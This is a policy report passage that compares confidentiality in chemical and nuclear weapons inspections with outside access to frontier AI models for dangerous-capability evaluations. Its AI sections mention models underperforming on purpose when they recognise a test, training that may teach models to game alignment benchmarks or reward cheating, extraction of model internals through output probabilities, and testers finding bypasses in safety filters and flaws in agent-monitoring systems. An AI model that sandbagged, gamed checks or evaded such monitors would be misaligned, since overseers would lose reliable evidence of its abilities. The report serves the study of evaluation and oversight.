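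The OPCW's Confidentiality Commission has 20 members, four from each of five regions, who serve in a personal capacity and may hold no other post in the organisation. The *Operating Procedures of the Confidentiality Commission* (2013), which member states revised in 2022, allow disputes to be settled by mediation, fact-finding, conciliation or arbitration. Companies cannot bring a case. Meetings are private, and the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague acts as an independent registry. The commission's recommendations do not bind the parties, and it can impose a binding decision only where two states have agreed to that in advance.

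The commission has apparently never decided a dispute. In May 2016, 19 years after its creation, the OPCW (2016) wrote that nobody had yet called on the commission to resolve one. Eight years later Melono welcomed its members to another mock case and told them they were ready "if called upon". Neither Russian officers' attempt to hack the OPCW in 2018 nor the leaks about its investigation at Douma, in Syria, seems to have brought the commission any work. Perhaps the rules prevent most disputes, or perhaps governments prefer to complain quietly to the Director-General. Either way, nobody can say from experience how well the commission would treat a company whose secret had got out.

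### Chemical analysis in blinded mode

Sampling is among the most intrusive things an inspector can do, because a few millilitres from a reactor may reveal ingredients that a company has hidden from its competitors for decades. To protect such secrets, the OPCW uses an instrument that can hide most of its results from the person operating it.

The treaty sorts the chemicals it controls into three schedules, based on how useful they are in weapons and what ordinary uses they have. Schedule 1 contains nerve agents, mustard gas and other chemicals with almost no peaceful use. Schedule 2 contains chemicals that could help make those in Schedule 1 but also have modest industrial uses. Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry produces in large quantities. Suppose a plant makes a Schedule 2 flame retardant using a secret additive. The inspectors need to know whether the plant makes what it has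 declared and nothing more dangerous, but they do not need to know about the additive.

1. An inspector, or a plant employee under the inspector's eye, draws a sample. The team dissolves it in a suitable liquid and injects it into a portable gas chromatograph, a long, narrow tube that different compounds pass through at different speeds. Say that five compounds emerge: the retardant, a solvent, two by-products and the additive.

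2. Each compound enters a mass spectrometer, which breaks its molecules into charged fragments and sorts them by mass. The pattern of fragments, called a spectrum, works rather like a fingerprint. Where two compounds emerge almost together, a program called AMDIS separates their patterns.

3. The program compares the patterns with the OPCW's Central Analytical Database, which holds the spectra of chemicals relevant to the treaty. It finds a match for the retardant.

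4. In ordinary use, an analyst could look at all five patterns and search for the others in large commercial libraries, which might identify the additive. In blinded mode, also called restricted mode, those libraries are unavailable, as the OPCW's description of its laboratory work indicates. The analyst sees only the match with the treaty database. If the plant had also been making a nerve agent in the database, the screen would show two names instead of one.

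5. Before leaving, the team deals with the data that the instrument has stored. If it cannot remove the irrelevant part, the storage device can remain at the plant.

The method depends heavily on the database. When member states first reviewed the treaty in 2003, the database covered more than 1,000 scheduled chemicals, according to the OPCW. The schedules include whole families of compounds with far more possible members than that, and a new agent might belong to none of them. In blinded mode, inspectors can't distinguish a poison missing from the database from a harmless trade secret, because neither appears on the screen. The organisation keeps adding spectra to reduce this risk. The OPCW reports that in 2024 its Executive Council approved two lists of new data on scheduled chemicals and two on other chemicals relevant to the treaty.

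Mistaken matches are a smaller but more awkward problem. An innocent by-product may resemble a listed chemical closely enough to produce a match, and an experienced analyst would want to examine the full pattern before accusing anyone. The plant then has a reason to reveal more than it had planned, because its secrecy is now the main obstacle to clearing its name.

Inspectors rarely take samples in factories, so the blinded instrument has been tested only lightly in industry. A US government notice to industry, *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006), announced that an 18-month trial of sampling at Schedule 2 plants would begin in July of that year. By the OPCW's annual counts, inspectors took samples in only 55 of 1,923 industry inspections between 2015 and 2024, a little under 3%. The pandemic accounts for part of the low total, since they took samples in only one inspection from 2020 to 2022,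 but even in 2015 they did so in only 11 of 241. Most visits rely on records, interviews and a look at the equipment.

An AI evaluator could build a similar filter that searched a model's answers for known dangerous methods and reported only the matches. Like the chemical database, it would miss anything that nobody had listed, including any new method a model invented. Such methods are a large part of what governments want an agency to find.

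### What the United States added

American companies and senators thought the treaty's own protections were insufficient. The convention forbids reservations to its articles, so the United States made its exceptions domestically. The Senate attached 28 conditions when it approved ratification in April 1997, and Congress put several of them into law the following year in the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act.

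The Act forbids sending any sample that inspectors collect in the United States to a laboratory abroad, so the OPCW can analyse these samples only on site or in American laboratories. The owner of a plant can also decide whether the plant's staff or the inspectors take the sample.

Inspectors also need a warrant if the owner refuses them entry. For a routine visit to a declared plant, US officials ask a judge for an administrative warrant, which requires little more than proof that the inspection follows the treaty's normal procedures. A state that suspects another of cheating can demand a challenge inspection at any site there. This type of inspection requires a criminal search warrant, and therefore probable cause. The evidence might be secret intelligence that a foreign government would be reluctant to show to an American judge. The Act also allows the President to refuse any inspection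 that may threaten national security.

Unlike the Belgian pesticide maker, an American company can sue the US government for its loss if an OPCW employee steals its trade secrets during an inspection. The government can then try to recover the money from whoever benefited, and the President must impose sanctions on foreign companies and governments that knowingly took part. The Senate's conditions require the United States to withhold half of its annual contribution to the OPCW if an employee wilfully discloses an American company's secrets, the disclosure causes the company financial loss, and the Director-General does not waive the employee's immunity.

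Critics argue that exceptions of this kind weaken verification, and their best evidence is the American ban on exporting samples. A finding convinces other governments when laboratories with no stake in the result reach it independently. After an incident in Ukraine in 2024, the OPCW gave a grenade shell and two soil samples to two designated laboratories, which separately identified the riot control agent CS. If the suspect site were in the United States, the samples could not leave the country, so every laboratory testing them would be American. The exception would also do serious harm if other countries copied it. At the end of 2024, only 25 member states had a laboratory that the OPCW had approved for analysing such samples. If all 193 members passed the American law, the other 168 could not send samples to any approved laboratory.

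Defenders reply that the United States would not have joined the convention in 1997 without the exceptions. The Senate approved it by 74 votes to 26, only seven votes more than the required two-thirds majority. Defenders add that routine inspections seldom involve samples, and that on-site analysis is usually enough when they do. As for warrants, the US constitution protects companies from unreasonable searches, and the convention allows for such constitutional obligations.

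The defence is persuasive for warrants at declared plants and for compensation, which costs the inspectors nothing and may make companies more willing to accept inspections. It is much less persuasive for the presidential veto, since challenge inspections are meant for sites that a government would rather keep closed. No state had requested one by the end of 2024, so the veto and the probable-cause rule remain untested. The defence is partly persuasive for the sample ban, which does little harm in an ordinary year but would do most of its harm in a serious dispute, when nobody would trust an American laboratory's results.

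The same temptation would arise under an AI treaty, but it would be concentrated in fewer countries. If the United States and China each prohibited test transcripts from leaving the country, the agency's foreign graders would have to travel to the transcripts, and two national laws would govern most of the world's frontier models. The founders could limit the damage by specifying in the treaty which exceptions are allowed. Compensation by the host government would be a good candidate, particularly if the agency was immune from lawsuits.

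### Why biology was harder

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectorate. From 1995 to 2001 its members negotiated a protocol that would have created one, with declarations, visits to laboratories and factories, and investigations of suspected violations. The draft had confidentiality provisions, and its routine visits were less intrusive than the OPCW's. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, and the negotiations collapsed.

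Commercial secrecy was one of several reasons the protocol failed. American drug and biotechnology companies feared that visits would expose their production methods, and the US government also wanted to protect its research on defence against biological attack. American officials doubted that the visits would catch a determined cheat, because the same fermenters can grow a vaccine or a weapon and a laboratory can destroy the evidence in hours. Some developing countries also wanted to relax export controls, which the United States wanted to keep. Better confidentiality rules alone would probably not have saved the protocol, because a government that expects inspections to find nothing will not accept even a small risk to its secrets.

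The companies' fear did have a basis specific to biology. A thief who steals a sample of a chemical product gets a few grams of it and some clues about how to make more. But a company's most valuable asset may be a strain of microbe that it has bred for years to produce a drug efficiently, and a thief who took a few living cells on a swab could grow as many more as he liked. Stolen model weights can likewise be copied any number of times.

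## What happened when inspectorates leaked or were accused of leaking?

Weapons inspectorates have lost secrets, or been accused of losing them, in four disputes that matter for an AI agency. According to press reports and a former inspector, the United States used UN inspections in Iraq for its own spying. Russian officers tried to hack the OPCW from a hotel car park. An OPCW inquiry found that two inspectors who disagreed with the organisation's report on a chemical attack in Syria had broken their duty of secrecy. Iran accuses the IAEA of passing secrets to Israel, but nobody has proved this. Iran has kept inspectors away from its bombed nuclear sites since June 2025.

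### Spying through UNSCOM

The UN Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) in April 1991, after the Gulf War, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles. UNSCOM had few employees of its own. Most of its inspectors were secondees, people lent to an international body by a government or company that remains their employer. It also depended on governments for intelligence, because Iraq was hiding documents and equipment and moving them before inspectors arrived.

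From about 1996, some UNSCOM inspectors carried radio scanners on surprise visits and recorded the radio traffic of Iraqi security units, hoping to learn where the units were taking hidden material. UNSCOM could not decode the recordings itself, so it turned to American, British and Israeli specialists. The units that guarded hidden weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein, so recordings that could help inspectors find weapons could also help someone kill him. Scott Ritter, an American inspector who ran much of this work and resigned in August 1998, said the United States had taken over the listening that year and shared little of what it heard.

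In March 1999 *The Washington Post* reported another operation, which UNSCOM had not authorised. American technicians had installed radio relays for UNSCOM's surveillance cameras and, according to the newspaper, had hidden antennas in them to pick up Iraqi military communications.

The evidence that UNSCOM itself eavesdropped is strong, since Ritter described it on the record and American officials acknowledged helping. The report about the hidden antennas relied largely on unnamed officials. Richard Butler, who led UNSCOM at the time, denied allowing any government to use it for espionage. Critics also alleged that the United States and Britain used inspection data to choose targets for four days of air strikes in December 1998. Many of the targets belonged to the security units that the inspectors had been studying, but no public inquiry has settled whether inspection data was used to choose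 them.

Iraq had called the inspectors spies for years, and in November 1997 it expelled the Americans among them. UNSCOM withdrew its staff just before the strikes, and Iraq never let them back. The newspaper reports then made UNSCOM hard to defend, even for governments that distrusted Iraq.

In December 1999 the Security Council replaced the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). The new inspectors were instead international civil servants, bound by the UN Charter's rule against taking instructions from governments, and the UN paid them out of Iraqi oil revenue. Their head, Hans Blix, accepted intelligence from governments but insisted that UNMOVIC give none in return. Iraq admitted the inspectors in November 2002 under threat of invasion, so their return is weak evidence that Iraq trusted the new rules.

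A UN salary removes one conflict of interest but doesn't protect inspectors from pressure or surveillance. Findlay (2020) notes in *The Role of International Organizations in WMD Compliance and Enforcement* that staff of the permanent inspectorates also swear loyalty to the organisation. An oath doesn't prevent eavesdropping, though, and Blix later said he suspected the United States of bugging his office and home. The switch to UN-paid staff also meant that UNMOVIC did without some of UNSCOM's most experienced people.

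That drawback would be greater for an AI agency, which would have fewer qualified people to choose from. It could still borrow experts from companies and governments to design tests and have its own employees handle the results. It would also have to examine any software or hardware that a member donated, given what the Americans reportedly hid in the camera relays.

### A hacking attempt from a hotel car park

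On 13 April 2018 Dutch military intelligence caught four Russians with a rented car outside the Marriott hotel in The Hague, next door to the OPCW. The boot contained an antenna pointing at the headquarters and equipment for intercepting Wi-Fi traffic and passwords. The Dutch government identified the men as officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. It expelled them that day and made the case public in October.

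The OPCW was then working on two cases of great interest to Russia. One was the March poisoning of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter in Salisbury, England. The other was a suspected chemical attack in the Syrian town of Douma, six days before the Dutch intervened. An intruder might have found laboratory data, travel plans or the names of witnesses. As a member state, Russia already had a right to the classified version of the OPCW's Salisbury report, but not to the working files behind it.

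The Dutch stopped the four men before they got into the network, and the attempt is well documented. The Dutch published photographs of the equipment and the men's diplomatic passports, and one of the men had kept a receipt for a taxi from a GRU building to a Moscow airport. American prosecutors charged all four in October. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, called the visit a routine trip, and no court has tested the evidence because the men went home.

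Russia did obtain a confidential laboratory result around that time. On 14 April Lavrov announced that a Swiss laboratory at Spiez had found traces of BZ, an incapacitating drug, in the Salisbury samples, and suggested that this cast doubt on the British account. The OPCW replied that its staff had put a precursor of BZ into a control sample to check that the laboratory was working properly. How Lavrov learned of the result is not publicly known. The expelled officers had train tickets to Switzerland and had looked up the Spiez laboratory, but Lavrov spoke before they could have used the tickets.

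The detail Lavrov gave was true but misleading, because his audience did not know about the control. To correct the impression, the OPCW had to reveal part of its quality checks. An AI agency that hid control questions among its real ones could face the same choice after a partial leak, and might have to reveal the controls to defend the result.

Russia stayed in the OPCW and continued to dispute its findings. The organisation strengthened its network security, and its members later set up a special fund for cybersecurity and physical security. Need-to-know rules and secrecy agreements would have done little to stop the men in the car, who were outsiders and not bound by them.

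### The Douma leaks

The attack on Douma on 7 April 2018 killed dozens of people. In March 2019 the OPCW's fact-finding mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical as a weapon, probably chlorine. Its mandate did not allow it to say who. But the report described two gas cylinders at the scene. If they had been dropped from the air, suspicion would fall on the Syrian government, since the rebels had no aircraft.

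Two months later a group of British academics published an internal engineering assessment by Ian Henderson, an OPCW inspector, who thought it more likely that someone had placed the cylinders by hand. From November 2019 WikiLeaks released emails and drafts. In an email from June 2018, another inspector, whom the press later identified as Brendan Whelan, complained that managers had edited a draft of the interim report so that it overstated the chemical evidence and omitted doubts about whether the victims' symptoms fitted chlorine.

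These documents exposed a disagreement among the staff, which put the organisation's credibility at risk in a case where a government was accused of killing its own citizens. They contained no instructions for making a weapon and no company secrets.

The OPCW's inquiry reported in February 2020 that both men, Henderson and Whelan, had breached their obligations to protect confidential information. They and their supporters said they had acted to correct the record after managers suppressed evidence. The Director-General, Fernando Arias, rejected this and said they were not whistleblowers. He said that Henderson had never been a member of the fact-finding mission, and that Whelan had left the OPCW in August 2018, before it did most of the analysis.

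The breach and the scientific dispute should be judged separately, because an inspector can break the rules and still be right about the chemistry. The leaks proved that staff had disagreed and that some had objected in writing at the time, but not that the published conclusion was wrong. The investigative group Bellingcat argued that the final report had already dealt with several of the complaints in the 2018 email.

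In January 2023 a separate OPCW team, which did have a mandate to name those responsible, reported reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped both cylinders and that the gas had killed 43 people whom the team had identified. After the Syrian government fell in December 2024, medics told the news agency AFP that officials had coerced them into denying the attack. This evidence counts heavily against Henderson's theory, although sceptics note that the 2023 team also belonged to the OPCW.

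Syria and Russia used the leaks to attack the report, and Russia arranged for Henderson to address members of the Security Council by video in January 2020. Arias stood by the report and declined to reopen it.

### Would a protected channel for dissent have prevented this?

A protected channel lets employees take a concern to someone outside their chain of command without risking their jobs. The Douma inspectors raised their concerns internally, but with managers who had a stake in the report. Whelan emailed his complaint to the Director-General's chief of cabinet. It seems to have had some effect, since the interim report that the OPCW published two weeks later was more cautious than the draft he had criticised.

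Henderson fared worse. The OPCW says that his assessment bore on who was responsible, which was outside the mission's mandate, and that it passed the work to the team that would later investigate responsibility. But in one of the emails WikiLeaks published, a senior official told staff to remove the assessment and all traces of it from the secure archive. Even if the official had a sound administrative reason, the instruction was unlikely to reassure an inspector who already suspected a cover-up.

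A panel of scientists with security clearance, independent of the Director-General, could have questioned both sides and given Henderson a written answer. It could also have attached his dissent and the reply to the confidential version that member states receive. The inspectors' supporters later made a similar request, urging the OPCW to let its Scientific Advisory Board hear the inspectors. The panel would have had to hear from former staff too, because Whelan had left before the final report came out.

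This may well not have been enough, for two reasons. A person who is certain that an official finding is false may leak after losing the argument, even if the panel treated them fairly. Syria would also have quoted an attached dissent at once, as it did the leaked one, and that prospect might have tempted managers to discourage dissent earlier and less visibly. On balance, a channel for dissent would probably have made the leaks less likely. It would also have weakened the claim that going public was the only way to be heard, and member states would have read Henderson's calculation alongside the objections to it.

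An AI agency needs such a channel more than the OPCW did. An evaluator who believes that managers are hiding a dangerous result has a serious moral reason to speak, but the proof might be a transcript that contains a working method for causing harm. The channel would have to let the evaluator show the transcript to someone qualified, without having to choose between staying silent and going to a journalist.

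### How Iran came to hold the IAEA's documents

The IAEA told its members on 31 May 2025 that it had conclusive evidence that Iran had actively collected and analysed the agency's highly confidential documents. According to NDTV's *Iran Obtaining Confidential Docs Shows Poor Cooperation*, Director General Rafael Grossi said the events dated back a few years. He denied that the documents were originally Iranian papers that Israel had seized and handed over, and said the agency had received documents from member states and written its own assessments.

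In its reply of 3 June, which the IAEA circulated as *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), Iran called the finding slanderous, demanded that the agency withdraw it, and objected that the agency had presented no proof. Outsiders can read the finding but not the evidence behind it, so they have to decide how far to trust the IAEA.

*Iran Used Secret U.N. Records To Evade Nuclear Probes* (Norman and Rasmussen, 2022) describes papers showing that Iranian officials obtained confidential IAEA reports between 2004 and 2006. The officials wrote notes on the reports and discussed how to answer the investigators, including by falsifying company records and cleaning up sites before inspectors arrived. They said they had obtained the reports through "intelligence methods". The papers came from Israeli intelligence, which had an interest in embarrassing Iran.

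If the papers are genuine, the IAEA's record up to 2010 was not as clean as it seemed, because by then Iran would have had the reports for at least four years. It is not publicly known whether the source was an employee, a member government or a hacker. Here the inspected state was stealing from the inspectors, which is the reverse of the usual worry about inspections. An AI developer that read an agency's notes this way would learn which of its answers the evaluators doubted.

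### Iran's accusation against the IAEA

In early June 2025 Iran announced that its spies had seized a large collection of Israeli documents. The semi-official Fars news agency said the documents proved "complete coordination" between the IAEA and Israel and that Iran's classified communications with the agency had secretly gone to Israel. Iranian media also alleged that the IAEA had given Israel the names of nuclear scientists whom Israel later assassinated.

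Ynet's *Iran publishes ‘sensitive’ Israeli documents, alleges IAEA-Israel collusion* reported that the papers Iran had released by then showed no such collusion. They were mostly emails in which a former Israeli envoy to the IAEA discussed an academic panel. The Associated Press reported that Grossi told reporters the material seemed to refer to Soreq, an Israeli research centre that the IAEA inspects, so Iran may well have stolen genuine material from Israel. That would not show what, if anything, the IAEA gave to Israel.

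The Jerusalem Post reported that in November 2025 Grossi repeatedly called the accusation lies and said that the attacked sites, and much of what went on inside them, were publicly well known. At least some of the scientists were publicly known too. A 2007 Security Council resolution had named Mohsen Fakhrizadeh and Fereydoun Abbasi for sanctions. Fakhrizadeh was assassinated in 2020, and Abbasi died in the Israeli attacks of June 2025. This argument shows that Israel could have managed without the IAEA's help, but not that it received none.

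The IAEA has acknowledged one mistake, in its report *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). After an inspection on 14 May 2025 at Fordow, an enrichment plant inside a mountain, inspectors accidentally took some pages of a design questionnaire to Vienna. The pages, which described part of the plant's interior, should have stayed in the agency's office at Fordow. The agency returned them on 26 May and told Iran that it regretted the oversight.

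Iran called this a breach of the safeguards agreement and withdrew its acceptance of the two inspectors. The IAEA considered the withdrawal unjustified, because the pages contained nothing that compromised the plant's security and nobody had broken confidentiality. But the IAEA was judging its own staff, and under the OPCW's stricter definition, a handling error that creates a clear risk of disclosure can count as a violation. American aircraft bombed Fordow less than four weeks after the pages were returned. No public evidence connects the two events, but the timing made it harder to convince Iran of an innocent explanation.

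Some confidential information about Iran leaks regularly. Reuters saw the IAEA's confidential report of May 2025, and the Associated Press saw another in November 2026 on the day that member states received it. The most likely sources are the governments that receive the reports. These leaks are far less serious than giving an air force a target list, but they give Iran a reason to assume that anything it tells the IAEA will leak.

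Iran also resents the agency receiving information about it from other governments. In its June reply, Iran complained that the agency based its assessments on documents from Israel, and Findlay notes that the IAEA secretariat felt obliged to examine what Israel supplied about Iran's past. An agency that refused such tips would miss real violations, but if it accepts them, its questions to the inspected state can seem to come from another government. A published answer may also reveal to that government whether its intelligence was correct.

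### The suspension law and what followed

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, and Israel attacked Iran the next day. The United States joined the attacks on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its inspections when the attacks began and decided by the end of June to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety. The Stimson Center says Iran expelled them on 4 July, which conflicts with the agency's account.

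A law that took effect on 2 July suspended Iran's cooperation with the IAEA and required Iran's Supreme National Security Council to approve any future inspection. Iran had accused the agency of siding with Western countries and providing a justification for the strikes, according to Reuters' *Iran enacts law suspending cooperation with IAEA* (2025). Parliament's stated reason was that the IAEA "plays a role in preparing for war and aggression", as quoted in JURIST's *Iran to cooperate with UN nuclear watchdog despite security concerns*. DW reported that the suspension would last until Iran had guarantees for the security of its nuclear facilities and scientists.

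The alleged leaks were therefore one grievance among several, and perhaps not the main one. Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, wrote Grossi four letters between 13 and 22 June, which are in a second IAEA *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). He accused Grossi of inaction and complicity, but not of passing on information. Iran might have restricted inspections after the bombing even without the leak allegations.

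Inspectors regained some access in August 2025, when they returned to the Bushehr nuclear power plant. In September, Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on steps towards wider inspections. Iran declared that agreement void in November, after the Board demanded an account of its enriched uranium. Newsday reported from an IAEA document that by February 2026 Iran had nevertheless let inspectors visit each undamaged facility at least once, except for an unfinished power plant at Karun. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. An interim deal with the United States in June called for Iran to dilute its enriched uranium, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), but the bombed sites stayed closed to inspectors.

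The accusation became more direct in November 2026, when Eslami said that Grossi was relaying information to Iran's enemies (Prensa Latina, *Iran accuses IAEA of sharing information with its adversaries*, 2026). The United States had recently offered up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear programme. Iran wrote to the IAEA that it was worried about the offer and stressed the need to keep the agency's work confidential. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is* (2026) made the letter public after AP reporters saw a confidential report describing it.

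*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reported that the only inspections in the quarter before the Board's 19 November meeting were at Bushehr. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of stonewalling. Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, answered that blaming Iran for the disruption reversed cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (PressTV, 2026). The IAEA's guidelines call for monthly checks on highly enriched uranium, but the agency has not been able to verify Iran's stockpile since June 2025. Its last estimate was 440.9 kg enriched to up to 60%.

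### When suspicion is enough

An inspectorate cannot prove that it never leaked, but it can record every copy and every reader and let the inspected party check that record. This would at least narrow an accusation to particular documents and people. The OPCW's list of what inspectors take away is a partial version of such a record. A full one might have quickly settled the quarrel over the Fordow pages, but it would probably not have reopened the bombed sites to inspectors, because Iran's fear of another attack does not depend on who supplied the coordinates.

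Iraq and Iran both shut inspectors out after air strikes by governments that belonged to the inspectorate or sat on the council that created it. Iraq's suspicion that inspectors were leaking information was well founded and Iran's was unproven, but the practical result was much the same. A country that hosts data centres might react similarly if it thought inspectors were mapping them for another country's air force or hackers.

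None of the four disputes was about a company's trade secrets, although much of the text of confidentiality rules deals with them. Commercial theft may have gone unnoticed, or companies may have settled it quietly. In the cases that became public, both the information and most of the people accused of taking it mattered to governments.

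## How much access do AI evaluators need, and what does it expose?

Companies have a good reason to share as little as possible with evaluators, who can't leak secrets they don't have. But an evaluator who sees too little may pass a dangerous model as safe. The right amount of access depends on the safety question, because each kind of access lets evaluators answer some questions and exposes particular secrets.

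### Three levels of access to a model

Suppose a model correctly answers only 10 of 100 questions about growing dangerous viruses. It may lack the knowledge to answer the rest, it may be refusing to share what it has, or it may be underperforming on purpose because it has recognised a test. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of access that help evaluators tell such explanations apart.

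With black-box access, evaluators send the model questions and read its answers. If the company supplies a "helpful-only" version, which it has not trained to refuse harmful requests, they can largely rule out refusals as the cause of a low score. The company may also show them the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. If the model reaches the right answer there and then gives a wrong one, it is probably holding back. Evaluators may also get checkpoints, copies of the model saved at different stages of training. If an early checkpoint scores 60 on a test and the finished model scores 10, safety training may have hidden the ability without removing it.

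Black-box access reveals little about how the company builds its models, although checkpoints would give a rival some idea of how training progressed. Its main weakness is that it can easily miss rare behaviour. If a model does something harmful with probability p each time someone makes a certain request, the chance of seeing it at least once in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a model misbehaves in 1 of every 10,000 responses to a request, an evaluator who tries the request 1,000 times has only about a 10% chance of seeing the misbehavior at least once, and needs roughly 30,000 attempts to raise that chance to 95%. A released model that received the same request 100 million times would misbehave about 10,000 times.

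Grey-box access adds some of the model's internals, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Evaluators can use these probabilities to calculate how likely the model is to produce a particular harmful answer, without waiting for the answer to appear. They may also be able to fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on their own examples. If a short round of fine-tuning raised the virology score from 10 to 70, the model probably already contained far more virology knowledge than its first answers suggested.

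The same numbers can reveal part of the model's design. A model might score 100,000 possible tokens by combining only 8,000 internal values. Every set of scores is then a mixture of the same 8,000 patterns, and an outsider who collects enough sets can count the patterns to learn the model's width, which is the number of internal values. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used this method on several OpenAI models and recovered the entire final layer of two older ones for less than $20.

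White-box access covers all of a model's internals, including its activations (the values it computes while working) and gradients (how a small change inside the model would alter its output). Evaluators can change the activations while the model is answering, or look for internal patterns associated with lying. This is the best way to investigate deliberate underperformance, but the methods are new, and a pattern that accompanies lying in one setting may mean something else in another. Charnock and colleagues warn that this access could help someone reconstruct parts of the model, possibly including its weights. The company can reduce this risk by keeping the weights on its own servers and having evaluators work on site or through a restricted interface. Secure enclaves may eventually reduce it further.

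### Documents, training records and time

Even with complete access to a model, an evaluator could not tell whether the company monitors its AI agents properly or whether a thief could copy the weights. Evaluators need documents and interviews with staff to find out. Documents also help them interpret their own tests. A low virology score is more believable if the company can show that it removed virology papers from the training data, but the records that prove this also describe part of its training recipe.

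Transcripts from training are even more sensitive, because a rival could use them to copy the training. They record the tasks the model attempted and the behaviour that was rewarded. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that companies report results on alignment benchmarks, which test whether a model behaves as intended, but that it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game them. An evaluator who read the transcripts might find that the model had practised on tasks very similar to the test, or that it had been rewarded for cheating.

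In August 2026 the AI developer Anthropic published a risk report stating that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, which gave a central estimate just below a twofold speedup. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. The nonprofit evaluator METR read the private version and calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one leading indicator.

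In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Evaluators could not have learned this by questioning a model.

Time also limits what evaluators can find. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues note that the UK AI Security Institute and the evaluator Apollo Research had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one to three weeks, evaluators can usually run existing tests and find obvious flaws, but they can't design new tests or repeat the ones that failed. A longer evaluation ties up company staff and may delay a launch. The model may also change in the meantime,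 so the version evaluators tested may differ slightly from the one the public gets.

Evaluators also need computing power. In October 2026 METR proposed ways to keep the public better informed about the risk that people lose control of AI, and reportedly asked for capacity to process about 400 million input tokens a minute, or roughly 3,000 novels' worth of English text. That rate makes sense if evaluators use models to read the records of a company's agents, which no human team could get through. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, a year at the full rate would cost about $210 million. METR's *Updates* put the commitments it raised in the six months to August 2026 at around $71 million. Even if evaluators used the full rate only occasionally, they would probably depend on the company for free computing power, and the company could slow the work by rationing it.

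### The dispute over narrow access

Companies argue that every additional person and computer with access gives thieves another way in. An evaluator's computers may be easier to break into than a developer's, and METR (2026) has described two near misses of its own. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and used it to spend a large amount of credit. In May, others probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. The March theft would have been much more serious if the key had given access to an unreleased model without refusals.

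Developers also worry about insiders. An evaluator with a helpful-only model could use it to plan a cyberattack, and one who works for several companies may carry knowledge between them. Evaluators' notes on how they got past a safety filter would help anyone else do the same.

Evaluators reply that narrow access produces false reassurance. If they test a model for five days through a restricted interface and find nothing, the company can announce that independent experts examined it, and few readers will ask what the experts couldn't see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that most outside assessments rely on public information and products, which rarely reveal whether a company softened or withheld bad results. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that evaluations inside a company may also achieve little if the evaluators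 lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

The people making this argument would often benefit from it. Brundage's co-authors include staff of METR and Apollo Research, which would get some of the work. But they can point to results. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Later in 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent an employee to do the same at OpenAI, and the two found more vulnerabilities there. Outsiders testing the public products would have had little chance of finding these flaws.

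On the published evidence, narrow tests have missed important things, while known security incidents at evaluators have done little damage. But the theft of a single frontier model could do enough damage to reverse that balance, so the evidence does not justify giving every evaluator full access. Charnock and colleagues suggest black-box access for minor updates and low-risk models, grey-box access for significant jumps in ability, and white-box access for the largest jumps or when the decision to release depends on the result. This is sensible, but someone has to judge the size of the jump before the test, and if the company decides, it can choose the shallow test by calling its new model a minor update.

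### Government evaluators

The UK AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, relies on companies' voluntary cooperation. So does its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Commerce Department. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give CAISI's predecessor access to major new models before and after release. Some of this access goes beyond putting questions to a model. By September 2025, Anthropic had given both bodies the scores that its safety filters assigned to requests, a form of grey-box access. The testers found a bypass serious enough that Anthropic restructured the filters.

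Under the voluntary scheme in President Trump's executive order of June 2026, a developer can offer up to 30 days for review or stay out altogether. Thirty days is about 21 working days, so a developer that gave the full period would roughly match the European code.

The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, has the strongest legal powers. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model to check compliance when the company's documents leave doubt, or to investigate risks that could affect the whole EU. It can demand access through an interface or other technical means, including the source code, and can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. But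 the Act largely exempts research and testing carried out before a model goes on the market, so Article 92 is a weak basis for inspecting an unreleased model.

Article 78 contains the Act's confidentiality rules. Officials may ask only for data they strictly need to assess the risk or exercise their powers. They must protect trade secrets and source code, and delete the data once they no longer need it. Deletion protects companies, but it could destroy records an evaluator would need to defend a finding later. The article allows the Commission and member states to share confidential information with regulators in other countries that have signed a suitable confidentiality arrangement. It does not mention international bodies, so an AI agency would probably need its own agreement.

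### Private evaluators and the promised auditors

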